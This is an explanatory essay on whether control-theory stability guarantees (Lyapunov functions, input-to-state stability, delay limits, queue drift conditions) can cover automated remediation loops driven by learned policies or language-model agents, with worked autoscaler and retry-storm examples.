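# Can control-theoretic stability guarantees apply to learned automated remediation loops?

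## Remediation loops, feedback and what a stability guarantee says

An automated remediation loop is software that monitors a live system, diagnoses faults, carries out repairs and checks whether they worked. The system may be a web service, a cluster of servers or a power grid. Operators have run simple loops with hand-written rules for decades. In newer loops, a learned component chooses the repair. This component may be a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) or an agent built on a large language model.

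Control theory is the mathematics of systems that act on measurements of themselves. It provides proofs that certain feedback loops settle down instead of making matters worse, which engineers use to design aircraft and machinery. Whether these proofs carry over to learned repair software depends largely on what they assert and which systems they cover.

### One overload, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs on four identical servers, and its operators want each to average 60% processor use, which leaves room for surges. A sale starts and the average climbs to 90%. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, a component called the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler deals with this. (A pod is Kubernetes' unit of running software; count one pod as one server here.) The official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, describes a loop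 that by default runs every 15 seconds and computes

$$\text{desired servers} = \left\lceil \text{current servers} \times \frac{\text{measured use}}{\text{target use}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Four times 90/60 is 6, so the autoscaler adds two servers. If the same work now spreads evenly over six machines, average use falls to 60% and the next check finds nothing to do.

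Two further settings keep the autoscaler from reacting to every fluctuation in its measurements. It makes no change when the ratio of measured to target use is within 10% of 1, and it removes servers only down to the highest count it has recommended in the past five minutes. Without these settings, even a one-line formula could keep adding and removing servers, a problem known in Kubernetes as thrashing or flapping.

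Most remediation involves more than changing the number of servers. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. Repairs can backfire. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the examples of a restart that corrupts work in progress and a rollback that removes capacity just as demand spikes. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) points out that restarting one service can also set off timeouts and retry storms, in which clients all resend their failed requests. The repair changes the system, the changed system produces the next measurements, and those measurements trigger the next repair. Because of this feedback, a sequence of individually sensible repairs can still end badly.

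### Where the learned parts enter

A reinforcement-learning autoscaler replaces the formula with a trained policy. The usual reason, given in *VERA* (2026) for scaling memory in high-performance computing jobs, is that threshold rules react only after use has crossed a limit, whereas each scaling action affects later states and so should be chosen with them in mind. Some designs give the policy less control. The policy in *Learning to Remember* (2026) sets the autoscaler's utilization target (the 60% above) and a limit on incoming traffic, but leaves the server count to Kubernetes, whose fail-safes stay in place.

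Language-model agents choose among different kinds of repair. The same symptom might lead to a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, according to *Execute mitigations*, Microsoft's documentation for an agent that looks after cloud services. Operators can require a person to press "Approve" before each infrastructure change, or they can let the agent act without waiting, as Microsoft's *Run modes* explains. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that agents repairing a production cloud network resolve over 90% of well-understood failures without a person and carry out unneeded repairs in under 5% of cases.

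These agents have improved quickly. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 failures in live test systems. The agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures, depending on the agent and the model behind it. By October, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) were reporting 100% success at diagnosis and repair together in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, in a chart labeled SREGym-Lite. But in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 language-model systems from the research literature and found only two that could change the live system without a new human decision.

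Unlike a perfect benchmark score, which is evidence about the failures in the benchmark, a stability guarantee covers every starting state in a stated set, including those nobody has tried.

### Plant, controller, closed loop

Control engineers call the live system the *plant*. Its *state* $x(k)$ at step $k$ is a list of numbers that suffices, together with whatever acts on the plant next, to work out the state at step $k+1$. For the shop this might be the number of servers, the load and the length of the queue of waiting requests. The *controller*, or *policy*, is the rule $\pi$ that turns observations into an action $u(k)$, such as "add two servers". A *disturbance* $d(k)$ is an influence the controller does not choose, like the start of the sale. In symbols,

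$$x(k+1) = F\big(x(k),\,u(k),\,d(k)\big), \qquad u(k) = \pi\big(x(k)\big).$$

(Writing $\pi(x(k))$ assumes that the controller sees the whole state, which in a large computer system it hardly ever does.)

The plant and controller, each acting on the other, form the *closed loop*. With no disturbance, the two equations combine into one, $x(k+1) = f(x(k))$. An *equilibrium* is a state that $f$ maps to itself, so the loop stays there once it arrives. Six servers at 60% under constant load is an equilibrium. So is a crashed service whose remediation software has stopped acting, so a proof that a loop "reaches equilibrium" doesn't by itself show that it reaches the desired one. By convention, $x$ usually measures the distance from the desired equilibrium, which is then at $x = 0$.

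### Stability and its proof

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, collect the standard definitions for systems that move in steps. The equilibrium is *stable* if a small push leads only to small deviations, forever after: for every tolerance $\epsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

$$\|x(0)\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|x(k)\| < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0.$$

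Stability does not require the deviation to ever go away. The equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and $x(k)$ also tends to 0 whenever it starts close enough to 0. People who want a remediation loop to "recover" want asymptotic stability.

Checking either definition directly would mean following every possible run forever. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around that in the 1890s. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ assigns a number to each state, a bit like the height of a ball in a bowl. It has to satisfy

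$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(f(x)) - V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every other } x \text{ in a region } D \text{ around } 0.$$

If $V$ is continuous and $f$ is locally Lipschitz (nearby states have proportionately nearby successors), such a $V$ proves asymptotic stability. With "$\le 0$" in place of "$< 0$", it proves only stability. Bof and colleagues use the same name for a $V$ that meets this weaker condition.

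$V$ falls at each step and cannot go below zero, so it must approach some level. If that level were above zero, the state would stay in a closed, bounded band of states away from the equilibrium. The drop in $V$ per step has a positive minimum on such a band, so enough steps would carry $V$ below the level it approaches, which is a contradiction. $V$ therefore approaches zero, and a condition on single steps is enough to guarantee that the state converges to the equilibrium.

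Nothing in this argument depends on how the controller came about. A neural network is as eligible as a hand-written formula, provided somebody can write down $f$ and check the inequality over all of $D$. (The continuity condition already gives trouble with ordinary autoscalers, since a rule that rounds up and ignores differences under 10% jumps at its thresholds.)

*Nonlinear Systems and Control* (Schuster, 2024) defines the *region of attraction* as the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. If that set includes every state, the equilibrium is *globally* asymptotically stable. A local guarantee covers only starting states near the equilibrium, so it can be true but nearly useless. For example, it might cover the loss of one server in a hundred but not the loss of thirty.

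*Forward invariance* means that a state which starts inside a set $S$ never leaves it: if $x(0) \in S$, then $x(k) \in S$ for all $k \ge 0$. A Lyapunov function $V$ provides such sets. If the states with $V(x) \le c$ form a closed, bounded set inside $D$, then the whole set belongs to the region of attraction, and the loop cannot leave it because leaving would require $V$ to rise. Invariance is also useful without an equilibrium, when the aim is to keep a system out of dangerous states. Barrier functions are used for this.

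### The smallest example

Let $x$ be the shop's capacity shortfall: the capacity it needs minus the capacity it has, so that a negative $x$ means idle servers. Demand holds constant, and at each step the loop corrects a fraction $g$ of the shortfall. Then

$$x(k+1) = (1-g)\,x(k).$$

Try $V(x) = x^2$. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and over one step it changes by

$$V(x(k+1)) - V(x(k)) = \big((1-g)^2 - 1\big)\,x(k)^2 = -g(2-g)\,x(k)^2.$$

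For nonzero $x$ this is negative exactly when $0 < g < 2$. Within that range the loop recovers from any shortfall whatever. Starting from 100:

| Fraction corrected, $g$ | Shortfall at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100, 20, 4, 0.8 | smooth recovery |
| 1.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5 | recovery with overshoot |
| 2 | 100, −100, 100, −100 | endless flapping |
| 2.5 | 100, −150, 225, −337.5 | growing swings |

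The Kubernetes formula corresponds to $g = 1$, apart from rounding and the 10% tolerance, so it reaches the right replica count in one step if load spreads evenly.

In the row for $g = 1.5$, the loop is asymptotically stable, but the set of states with $0 \le x \le 100$ is not forward invariant, because 100 maps to −50. People often confuse these two properties. The overshoot is acceptable if surplus capacity costs nothing, but a proof of stability does not rule it out even when −50 means shutting down servers that hold customers' data.

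Suppose the controller orders enough servers to close 80% of the gap, but each new server does three times the work that the model assumes. The true $g$ is then 2.4, and the shortfall runs 100, −140, 196. If the shop's cloud account allows only 50 more units of capacity, a shortfall of 100 falls to 50 and stays there. If demand grows by 10 units every step and $g = 0.8$, the shortfall settles at 12.5 instead of zero, the kind of bounded error that input-to-state stability describes. The example also assumes that new servers start working the moment the loop orders them, and delay alone can shrink the safe range of $g$.

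The proof is correct in all of these cases. Every such guarantee means that a model has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. The equation for $x(k+1)$ is only as accurate as the measurements of the shop behind it.

The same goes for guarantees about language-model agents. STRATUS, one of the two agents with write access in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, has a guarantee called "Transactional Non-Regression", under which a repair attempt should not leave the system worse off. This guarantee depends on exclusive write access, an undo that faithfully restores the earlier state, and bounded risk. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has measured it in production. Malik uses "safety guarantees" more loosely, to mean permission checks, caps on how many devices one action can affect, and automatic rollback. These are sensible engineering controls, but they are not backed by a theorem.

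### The idea arrives in computing

In 2005 Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues at IBM and Columbia University proposed basing automated operations on control theory, in *A Control Theory Foundation for Self-Managing Computing Systems*. IBM was then promoting "autonomic computing", in which a software manager surrounds each resource and runs a cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution using a shared store of knowledge. Diao and colleagues observed that this design was already, in effect, a feedback controller. The manager is the controller, the resource is the plant, and the settings the manager can change are the control inputs. Today's operations agents extend the same cycle, according to Zhao and colleagues.

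They thought the connection mattered because automated operations were still limited in scope two decades after the idea was introduced. They believed this was partly due to the lack of "a fundamental understanding of how automated actions affect system behavior", especially stability. As an example, they showed an Apache web server with a badly designed controller. The server ran without feedback for 300 seconds. Then the controller, set to hold processor use at 50%, came on and overreacted to random variation in the measurements. Processor use swung more and more widely until it hit the limits of the scale.

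Diao and colleagues called a system stable if bounded inputs always produce bounded outputs, which differs from Lyapunov's definition. They added that no real computer produces an unbounded output, so instability appears in practice as large oscillations between extremes. They also spoke of stability only "within an operating region", meaning a range of workloads and settings, a weaker claim than global stability.

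For a positive example they took IBM's Lotus Domino mail server. They varied the limit on connected users, $u$, recorded the number of active requests, $y$, once a minute, and fitted

$$y(k+1) = 0.43\,y(k) + 0.47\,u(k),$$

with both quantities measured from a normal operating point. Hold $u$ still and this is the shortfall example again, with $1 - g = 0.43$: each minute leaves 43% of the previous deviation, and after five minutes about 1.5% remains. Adding a model of the sensor, they could calculate how a controller would behave before switching it on. One value of its tuning constant gave very slow convergence, and a value ten times larger gave much faster convergence.

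A second experiment, which fed into an IBM database product, had a less encouraging result. The controller slowed a backup job to limit other users' loss of throughput to 30%. It used a standard design that, in theory, removes all error once the system reaches a steady state. Under a steady stream of user requests, the measured loss was 38%. Diao and colleagues called this close to the target, and it was far better than the result with an unrestrained backup, which had cut throughput to between a quarter and a half of normal. But the backup's demand for resources fell throughout the run, so the system was never quite in the steady state that the theory assumes, which may explain part of the gap.

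Diao and colleagues acknowledged several gaps. Sensors often could not measure the quantity that operators cared about, so a controller might regulate a stand-in such as queue length very well while response times drifted. Some settings did not take effect immediately. Raising the Domino server's user limit, for example, did nothing until another user tried to connect. Experiments were slow to build (the database one took months), and the group proposed a shared testbed to speed them up. They also counted building models of the systems among the significant challenges in applying control theory to computers. Such models could come from fitting curves, from experiments like the one on Domino, or from first principles where someone understood the mechanism in enough detail, as with the protocol that governs internet traffic.

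## Describing a live system as a control problem

The Domino model had one measured quantity, one adjustable setting and a time step of one minute. Anyone who wants a guarantee for a remediation loop has to choose what to measure, what to adjust and how long each step lasts for a much messier system, and each choice limits what a proof can cover.

### State, measurements and actions

A controller needs a measurable goal. *Control Strategies for Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, by Filieri, Maggio and colleagues, describes goals that hold a quantity at a set value, keep it within a range, or minimize it subject to limits on other quantities. Before a controller can pursue "keep the shop healthy", someone must restate it as a goal like "average response time below 300 milliseconds".

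One of the shop's state variables is the length of its queue. Let $q(k)$ be the number of requests waiting at step $k$, $a(k)$ the number that arrive, $n(k)$ the number of working servers, and $c$ the number of requests each server handles per step. Then

$$q(k+1) = \max\big(0,\; q(k) + a(k) - c\,n(k)\big).$$

If servers take time to start, the state should also include servers that have been requested but are not yet running. Otherwise, two moments with the same queue and server count could have the same state but different futures, because ten servers are about to start in one case and none in the other. A learned policy with no memory whose only input is current utilization cannot distinguish these moments, however long it trains.

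A system is *observable* if you can work out its state from its measurements, and *controllable* if the available actions can drive it to its goal. Many classes of equations have standard tests for both properties, but according to Filieri and colleagues, it is still unclear how to check them for software. They point out, though, that adding a sensor to software often takes only a little code, while adding one to a physical plant can be prohibitively expensive.

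*What Can Control Theory Teach Us About Assurances in Self-Adaptive Software Systems?* (Litoiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) mentions old cruise controls as an example of insufficient actions. They controlled only the accelerator, so they could speed a car up but not slow it down. A remediation agent that can add and restart servers but cannot turn traffic away has a similar gap. Once demand exceeds the capacity it can add, none of its actions will shorten the queue.

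The last ingredient is the disturbances, which for the shop are mostly the arrivals $a(k)$. Feedback compensates for disturbances only up to some size and frequency, and Litoiu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can state those bounds for self-adaptive software. A shop can estimate from past sales how fast traffic climbs, but bounding the effects of a faulty software release is much harder.

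### Delay and the time step

In the shop example so far, a correction took full effect by the next check. Suppose now that it takes $d$ further steps to show up, because the readings are old, the servers boot slowly, or both. The shortfall then follows

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - g\,x(k-d).$$

To see when this loop is stable, try $x(k) = z^k$, where $z$ may be a complex number. Substituting and dividing by $z^{k-d}$ gives

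$$z^d(1-z) = g.$$

The loop is asymptotically stable exactly when all $d+1$ solutions $z$ have size below 1. For a very small positive $g$ they do: one lies near $1-g$ and any others lie near 0. As $g$ grows, stability ends when a solution first reaches size 1, at some $z = e^{i\theta}$. There,

$$1 - e^{i\theta} = 2\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\theta}{2}\big)\,e^{i(\theta-\pi)/2}.$$

Comparing sizes gives $g = 2\sin(\theta/2)$. Since $g$ is a positive real number, the angles must also cancel, so $d\theta + (\theta-\pi)/2 = 0$ and $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$. (The angles could instead add up to whole turns, but those solutions belong to larger $g$.) The loop is therefore stable only for

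$$0 < g < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)} = 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}.$$

Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_n+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits this condition to Levin and colleagues and to Kuruklis. It comes from ecology, and Levin and May published *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976) in a population biology journal.

The table shows how the loop responds to a sudden shortfall of 100 when $g = 0.8$. The third column gives the largest $g$ at which the shortfall shrinks without overshooting. For $d \ge 1$ it is $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$, a formula from *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009).

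| Delay $d$ | Stable below | No overshoot up to | Shortfall at successive steps with $g = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 100, 20, 4, 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 100, 100, 20, −60, −76, −28, 33, 55, 29: shrinking swings |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 100, 100, 100, 20, −60, −140, −156, −108, 4, 129, 215: growing swings |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.035 | stays at 100 for ten more steps, then falls below −780 |

A gain of 0.8 is stable with one step of delay and unstable with two. Kubernetes checks every 15 seconds by default, so two steps of delay mean that 45 seconds pass between a reading and the first reading that shows the effect of the response. If a virtual machine takes two and a half minutes to start and the reading is already 15 seconds old, the delay is $d = 10$ steps.

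Checking more often can make a loop unstable, because the loop may issue the same correction several times before the first one takes effect. If a correction takes a minute to show up, a loop that checks every 30 seconds has $d = 1$, and $g = 0.8$ is stable. If an operator shortens the interval to 15 seconds without changing $g$, $d$ rises to 3, the stability limit on $g$ drops to 0.445, and the loop's oscillations grow.

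Filieri and colleagues suggest two remedies for slow actions: wait until the effect of the last action is measurable, or act on a prediction. If the loop acts only once every $d+1$ steps, each action takes effect before the next, so the limit on $g$ is 2 again, but the loop doesn't respond to new disturbances while it waits. Prediction can be as simple as subtracting the capacity already on order. If $p(k)$ is the shortfall minus all outstanding orders, and the loop orders $g\,p(k)$, then $p(k+1) = (1-g)\,p(k)$ and the limit is also 2. Kubernetes' autoscaler has a similar safeguard. When it considers adding servers, it treats those that aren't ready yet as idle. But subtracting orders assumes that every ordered server arrives. If some fail to boot and the loop keeps counting them, it will order too few.

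Real delays also vary from one action to the next. Berezansky and Braverman prove that the shortfall still decays exponentially if the delay never exceeds $d$ steps and the gain, which may also vary, stays at or below the no-overshoot limit without fading to zero. For delays of up to two steps, $g = 0.14$ is therefore safe however the delay varies. This gain is less than a quarter of the limit for a constant delay, so the loop corrects the shortfall correspondingly slowly.

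Another of their results is that changing the gains over any finite stretch of time does not affect whether the equation is exponentially stable. Exponential stability therefore guarantees little about the short term. A loop could make a service unusable for an hour and still satisfy the theorem, so ruling that out also requires a bound on the size of the deviation.

### Quantities that flow and actions that jump

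Difference and differential equations suit quantities that change by amounts. The queue equation above comes from counting requests. The temperature $T$ of a server cabinet follows from the conservation of energy,

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - \frac{T - T_{\text{room}}}{R},$$

where $P$ is the heat the machines produce, $C$ is the heat needed to warm the cabinet by one degree, and $R$ measures how well the cabinet holds heat in. Voltages on a power grid obey circuit laws. Processor utilization has no comparable law, but it does vary over a continuous range, and an engineer can fit a curve to it.

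A loop cannot correct "a fraction of the error" with restarts, rollbacks, failovers (switching to a standby system) or configuration changes, because these actions can't be scaled to the size of the error. Litoiu and colleagues similarly contrast a physical controller's actions, which are single operations with clear effects, with a repair plan, which is a sequence of separate steps "with long lags and uncertain consequences".

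*Discrete-event models* describe such actions. A model lists the system's possible conditions, such as "running", "failed" and "restarting", and the events that move it from one to another. The controller can trigger some events, such as a restart, but has no control over others, such as a crash. An engineer writes assumptions about the environment and a goal in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. An algorithm then searches for a controller that meets the goal whenever the assumptions hold. The goal might be "never restart both copies of the database at once" or "every failed service eventually runs again". The second goal requires the assumption that restarts don't keep failing forever.

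Filieri and colleagues also cover probabilistic versions, in which an action may have several outcomes. Suppose a restart fixes a fault 90% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row all fail is one in a thousand. But if the cause is a corrupted file that every restart reloads, the third attempt is no more likely to work than the first, and the calculated guarantee is far too optimistic.

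A *hybrid model* combines both kinds of description. It has several modes, each with its own equations, and rules for switching between them. Suppose the shop has four servers that each handle 100 requests per step, and 330 requests arrive per step. With all four servers running, the queue shrinks by 70 per step. A restart takes one server offline for four steps, during which the queue grows by 30 per step. A plausible remediation rule would restart the slowest server if more than 100 requests are waiting.

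If 110 requests are waiting, the shop clears them in two steps when left alone. Under the rule, the loop restarts a server and the queue grows to 230. That exceeds 100, so the loop restarts another server, and the queue reaches 350, then 470, and so on. The queue never recovers, even though each restart follows the rule and completes as designed.

Requiring two ordinary steps between restarts solves the problem in this example. The queue goes from 110 to 230 during the first restart, then falls to 90 over the next two steps, so the rule doesn't fire again. Control engineers call such a minimum wait a *dwell time*. A proof for a hybrid loop has to cover the jumps and their timing as well as the equations inside each mode. The model also has to include the effects of each jump. This model assumes that a restart loses no requests and that clients don't resend waiting requests, though real clients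 often do.

### Fitting a model and leaving room for error

*System identification* means working out a plant's equations from measurements. Engineers usually choose the form of the equation and then fit coefficients such as the 0.43 and 0.47 in the Domino model. A model is *grey-box* if its form reflects some knowledge of how the system works, and *black-box* if it relies on the data alone.

Fitting a model to logs from a running loop can give the wrong result. An autoscaler adds servers when traffic is heavy, so its logs show many servers alongside slow responses. A model fitted naively to those logs would predict that adding servers slows responses. The usual remedy is to change the setting deliberately and record what follows, as Diao and colleagues did when they varied the mail server's user limit. Each such experiment carries some risk on a live system.

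Since no fit is exact, the design needs a margin. Take the simplest useful model, $y(k+1) = \alpha\,u(k)$, in which the setting $u$ moves the measured output $y$ in proportion to a coefficient $\alpha$. The engineer estimates this coefficient as $\hat\alpha$. The controller adjusts the setting by $g/\hat\alpha$ times the current error $e(k)$, the target minus the output. If the true effect is $\Delta$ times the estimate, so that $\alpha = \Delta\hat\alpha$, then

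$$e(k+1) = (1 - \Delta g)\,e(k).$$

This is the shortfall example with $g$ replaced by $\Delta g$, and it is stable for $0 < \Delta g < 2$. With $g = 0.8$, the setting can have up to 2.5 times the expected effect before the loop becomes unstable. One step of delay reduces this *gain margin* to 1.25, and two steps eliminate it. With $g = 0.3$, the margins are about 6.7 without delay, 3.3 with one step of delay and 2.1 with two. However, even without delay, the loop takes 13 steps instead of 3 to remove 99% of an error.

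Even a margin of 6.7 may be too small for a quantity like response time. In the simplest standard queue model, with one server and random arrivals, average response time is proportional to $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is utilization. That curve is 25 times steeper at 90% utilization than at 50%. If a controller regulates response time by adjusting how much traffic it admits, and its model was fitted during light traffic, it could therefore be far outside its margin during a surge.

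Other changes can invalidate a model without any warning in the equations:

- A deployment changes how long each request takes, and with it $\alpha$.
- A new dependency can reverse the effect of an action. If the servers now share a database that is already overloaded, each added server slows all of them down. Then $\Delta$ is negative and the error grows at every step, whatever the margin.
- Saturation removes the effect altogether. Suppose the shop has reached its server limit while 50 units short, and a loop with $g = 0.8$ goes on raising its request. After ten steps it has asked for 400 units that don't exist, and when demand drops it has to work through that backlog before it removes a single real server. Engineers prevent this "windup" by freezing the request at the limit.
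- A changed workload, such as more searches and fewer purchases, can use different parts of the system, so that the old state variables no longer predict what happens next.

### What research on self-adaptive software has found

In *Control-Theoretical Software Adaptation*, Shevtsov, Berekmeri and colleagues reviewed 42 studies that applied control theory to software between 2000 and 2016. They excluded controllers based on machine learning and work that only managed hardware resources. Most of the studies acknowledged that software is complex and nonlinear, but only 11 used a nonlinear model. The rest used linear models for practical reasons. Software has no physical laws from which to derive a detailed model, such a model may be wrong after the first software update, and linear models permit stronger guarantees.

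Guarantees were a leading reason for using control theory, yet only 13 of the 42 studies proved any, and only two validated their work in industry. Only seven explained how their sensors and actuators worked, which a reader would need to know to judge the delay in the loop. Shevtsov and colleagues also found that most of the studies ignored whether a change leaves the software in a consistent state. Some changes require a partial or complete reboot, which they consider a critical problem for controllers that act at short intervals.

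Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio (2014), in *Automated design of self-adaptive software with control-theoretical formal guarantees*, tried to make these methods usable by people without training in control. Their method automatically builds an approximate model of the software and a matching controller, then updates the model as the system runs to correct for the initial approximation and for later changes. They applied it to three case studies from different domains. The method belongs to a family that accounts for ten of the studies in the review, all of which use roughly the one-coefficient model above. Stability proofs in this family typically require a design parameter, equivalent to $1-g$ here, to stay within a fixed range.

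Updating the model replaces the assumption that $\alpha$ stays constant with the assumption that the estimate keeps up with changes in $\alpha$. This is an improvement when $\alpha$ changes gradually. However, a loop that stays at its target produces little information about $\alpha$, so the estimate can be out of date when a disturbance arrives. Updating also adds a second feedback loop around the first, and showing that the inner loop is stable for each fixed estimate doesn't prove that the two loops are stable together.

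The same three researchers extended the approach to several goals at once in 2015. In the later survey, which all three co-wrote, Filieri and colleagues say that no general method for automatic controller design is known and that automation usually restricts both the models and the guarantees. Litoiu and colleagues go further, arguing that most practical adaptive systems are too complex for classical control methods to apply directly. They would use control theory mainly as a source of design questions. For example, they consider whether an action raises or lowers a metric more important than exactly how much it does so.

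For scaling servers or limiting traffic, their view seems too pessimistic. The quantities are continuous, the sign of the effect is usually known, and a modest gain leaves room for a poor estimate of its size. Repairing faults is harder, because the main events a remediation loop exists to handle include drastic disturbances such as a failed component or a sudden loss of resources. Shevtsov and colleagues report that the usual linear models become ineffective under such disturbances, and that there is too little evidence that updating the models online solves this for software.

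## Choosing which property to guarantee

Even with a perfect model, someone has to choose which property to prove. "Stable" has several precise meanings, and a remediation loop can satisfy any of them during a serious outage.

| Property | What it guarantees | An outage it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic stability | Once disturbances stop, the state returns to its target | Recovery that takes a week |
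| Input-to-state stability | Bounded disturbances cause bounded deviations | Deviations within the bound but too large for users |
| Positive recurrence | A randomly changing system keeps coming back to every state, in finite time on average | Months in a bad state |
| Forward invariance | The state never leaves a chosen set | A system that stays in the set and does no useful work |
| Eventual convergence | Once faults stop, the system comes to match its specification and stays that way | Any finite delay, or faults that never stop |

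### Disturbances that keep coming

Asymptotic stability describes a loop that nothing disturbs any more, but a live service always has changing traffic. *Input-to-state stability* (ISS) covers this case. Suppose the shop's loop corrects a fifth of its capacity shortfall at each step, while changes in demand add $d(k)$, which is never larger than $e$ in size:

$$x(k+1) = 0.8\,x(k) + d(k), \qquad |d(k)| \le e.$$

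Applying this rule $k$ times gives

$$|x(k)| \;\le\; 0.8^k\,|x(0)| + e\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \cdots) \;=\; 0.8^k\,|x(0)| + 5e.$$

The first term is what remains of the initial shortfall. Less than 1% is left after 21 steps, or about five minutes if the loop runs every 15 seconds. The second term does not decay. If demand changes by at most 4 units per step, the eventual shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 20 units.

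Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, gives the general definition for continuous time. In steps, it reads

$$|x(k)| \;\le\; \beta\big(|x(0)|,\,k\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{i<k}|d(i)|\Big).$$

Here $\beta$ grows with the initial deviation and fades to zero over time, while $\gamma$ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size. In the example, $\beta$ is $0.8^k|x(0)|$ and $\gamma$ is multiplication by 5. A Lyapunov-style test also works if $V$ is allowed to rise by no more than an amount that depends on the disturbance. With $V = |x|$, each step changes $V$ by at most $-0.2|x| + e$, so $V$ falls whenever the shortfall $|x|$ exceeds $5e$.

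A loop is ISS if suitable functions $\beta$ and $\gamma$ exist, and Sontag explicitly sets aside their exact values. An operator who knows only that a loop is ISS therefore can't tell whether a 10% rise in traffic will add a millisecond or a minute to response times.

Asymptotic stability does not imply ISS, even when it is global. Sontag's counterexample is $\dot x = -\arctan x + u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$ and $u$ is the disturbance. With $u=0$, the state returns to zero from anywhere. But the correction $\arctan x$ never exceeds about 1.57, so a constant disturbance of 2 makes the state grow without limit. The shop has the same problem if it can add at most 50 units of capacity per step. It recovers from any shortfall while demand is constant, but if demand grows by 60 units per step, the shortfall keeps growing. All real remediation loops have such limits, so an ISS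 claim about one should include a maximum disturbance.

The bound also depends on which events count as disturbances. If the shop loses 200 units of capacity, setting $e = 200$ gives a bound of 1,000, because the formula allows for the same loss at every step. Treating the loss as a new starting state gives a much better bound: 200 units, shrinking by a fifth per step, plus the usual $5e$ for ordinary changes in demand.

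### Random arrivals

Worst-case bounds work poorly for random traffic. If requests arrive at an average of 9.5 per second, 20 may arrive in a single second. A server that handles 10 per second can easily recover from that, but if the bound allows 20 requests in every second, the worst case is a queue that grows forever. Queueing theory therefore uses averages.

The usual model of a queue is a *Markov chain*, a system that moves randomly between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A chain is *positive recurrent* if the average time it takes to return to any state is finite. If it can also get from every state to every other, the proportion of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value in the long run. Positive recurrence is the standard meaning of "stable" for a queue.

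The standard proof uses the *Foster–Lyapunov drift condition*, which replaces "falls at every step" with "falls on average, outside a finite set". It requires a function $V \ge 0$, a finite set of states $C$ and a number $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(X(k+1)) - V(X(k)) \,\big|\, X(k) = x\big] \le -\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside } C,$$

and that the expected value of $V$ one step after any state in $C$ is finite. If the chain can get from every state to every other, it is then positive recurrent. The reasoning resembles Lyapunov's. $V$ loses at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average and cannot go below zero, so from a state $x$ the chain reaches $C$ within $V(x)/\varepsilon$ steps on average.

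If a server handles 10 requests per second on average and 9.5 arrive, the number of requests present, $V$, falls by an average of 0.5 per second whenever it is above zero. With the empty queue as $C$, the server is positive recurrent, and a backlog of 100 requests takes an average of 100/0.5 = 200 seconds to clear. This guarantee is useful because it includes a recovery time and $C$ contains only a healthy state.

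### A queue that recovers too late

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) adds realistic client retries to this server. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer, then send the request again, up to three times. The original request stays in the queue, so the server still spends time on it after the client has stopped waiting.

The server clears 10 requests per second, so a request that joins a queue of 90 waits about nine seconds. At this queue length, roughly half of all attempts time out. If half of the retries also time out, each request leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts on average, and 9.5 requests per second become almost 18 attempts per second. If every attempt times out, they become 38 attempts per second.

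Retries start to overload the server before the queue reaches 90. Its spare capacity is only about 5% of its normal load, so it can't keep up once about one attempt in twenty times out. Service times vary at random in this model, and a request that joins a queue of about 75 already has a one-in-twenty chance of waiting more than nine seconds. Past that point, a longer queue causes more retries, which lengthen the queue further.

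Alvaro and colleagues give several figures for the danger point. In plots of the model's average direction of movement, they put it at a queue length of about 65 in one place and about 100 in another. Recovery times from a full queue rise sharply once the maximum queue length passes about 75, and in another experiment the trap persists for maximum lengths above 90. Calibration may explain some of the spread, because they changed the model's timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds to match a detailed simulation, and that change alone raises the threshold of 90 to about 105.

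In the simulation, arrivals rose to 20 per second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue filled during the surge and was still full 600 seconds after it ended. Without retries, a backlog of 100 would have cleared in about 200 seconds.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern *metastable failure* in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). In such a failure, a trigger (here, the surge) puts the system into a bad state (the full queue), and a feedback loop (the retries) keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, found such failures in public incident reports from many organizations.

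### Why the stability theorem does not help

Alvaro and colleagues also report a proof that their model is positive recurrent, and conclude that "a full queue will drain almost surely". The theorem is correct, and the drift condition shows why it is compatible with the ten-minute outage.

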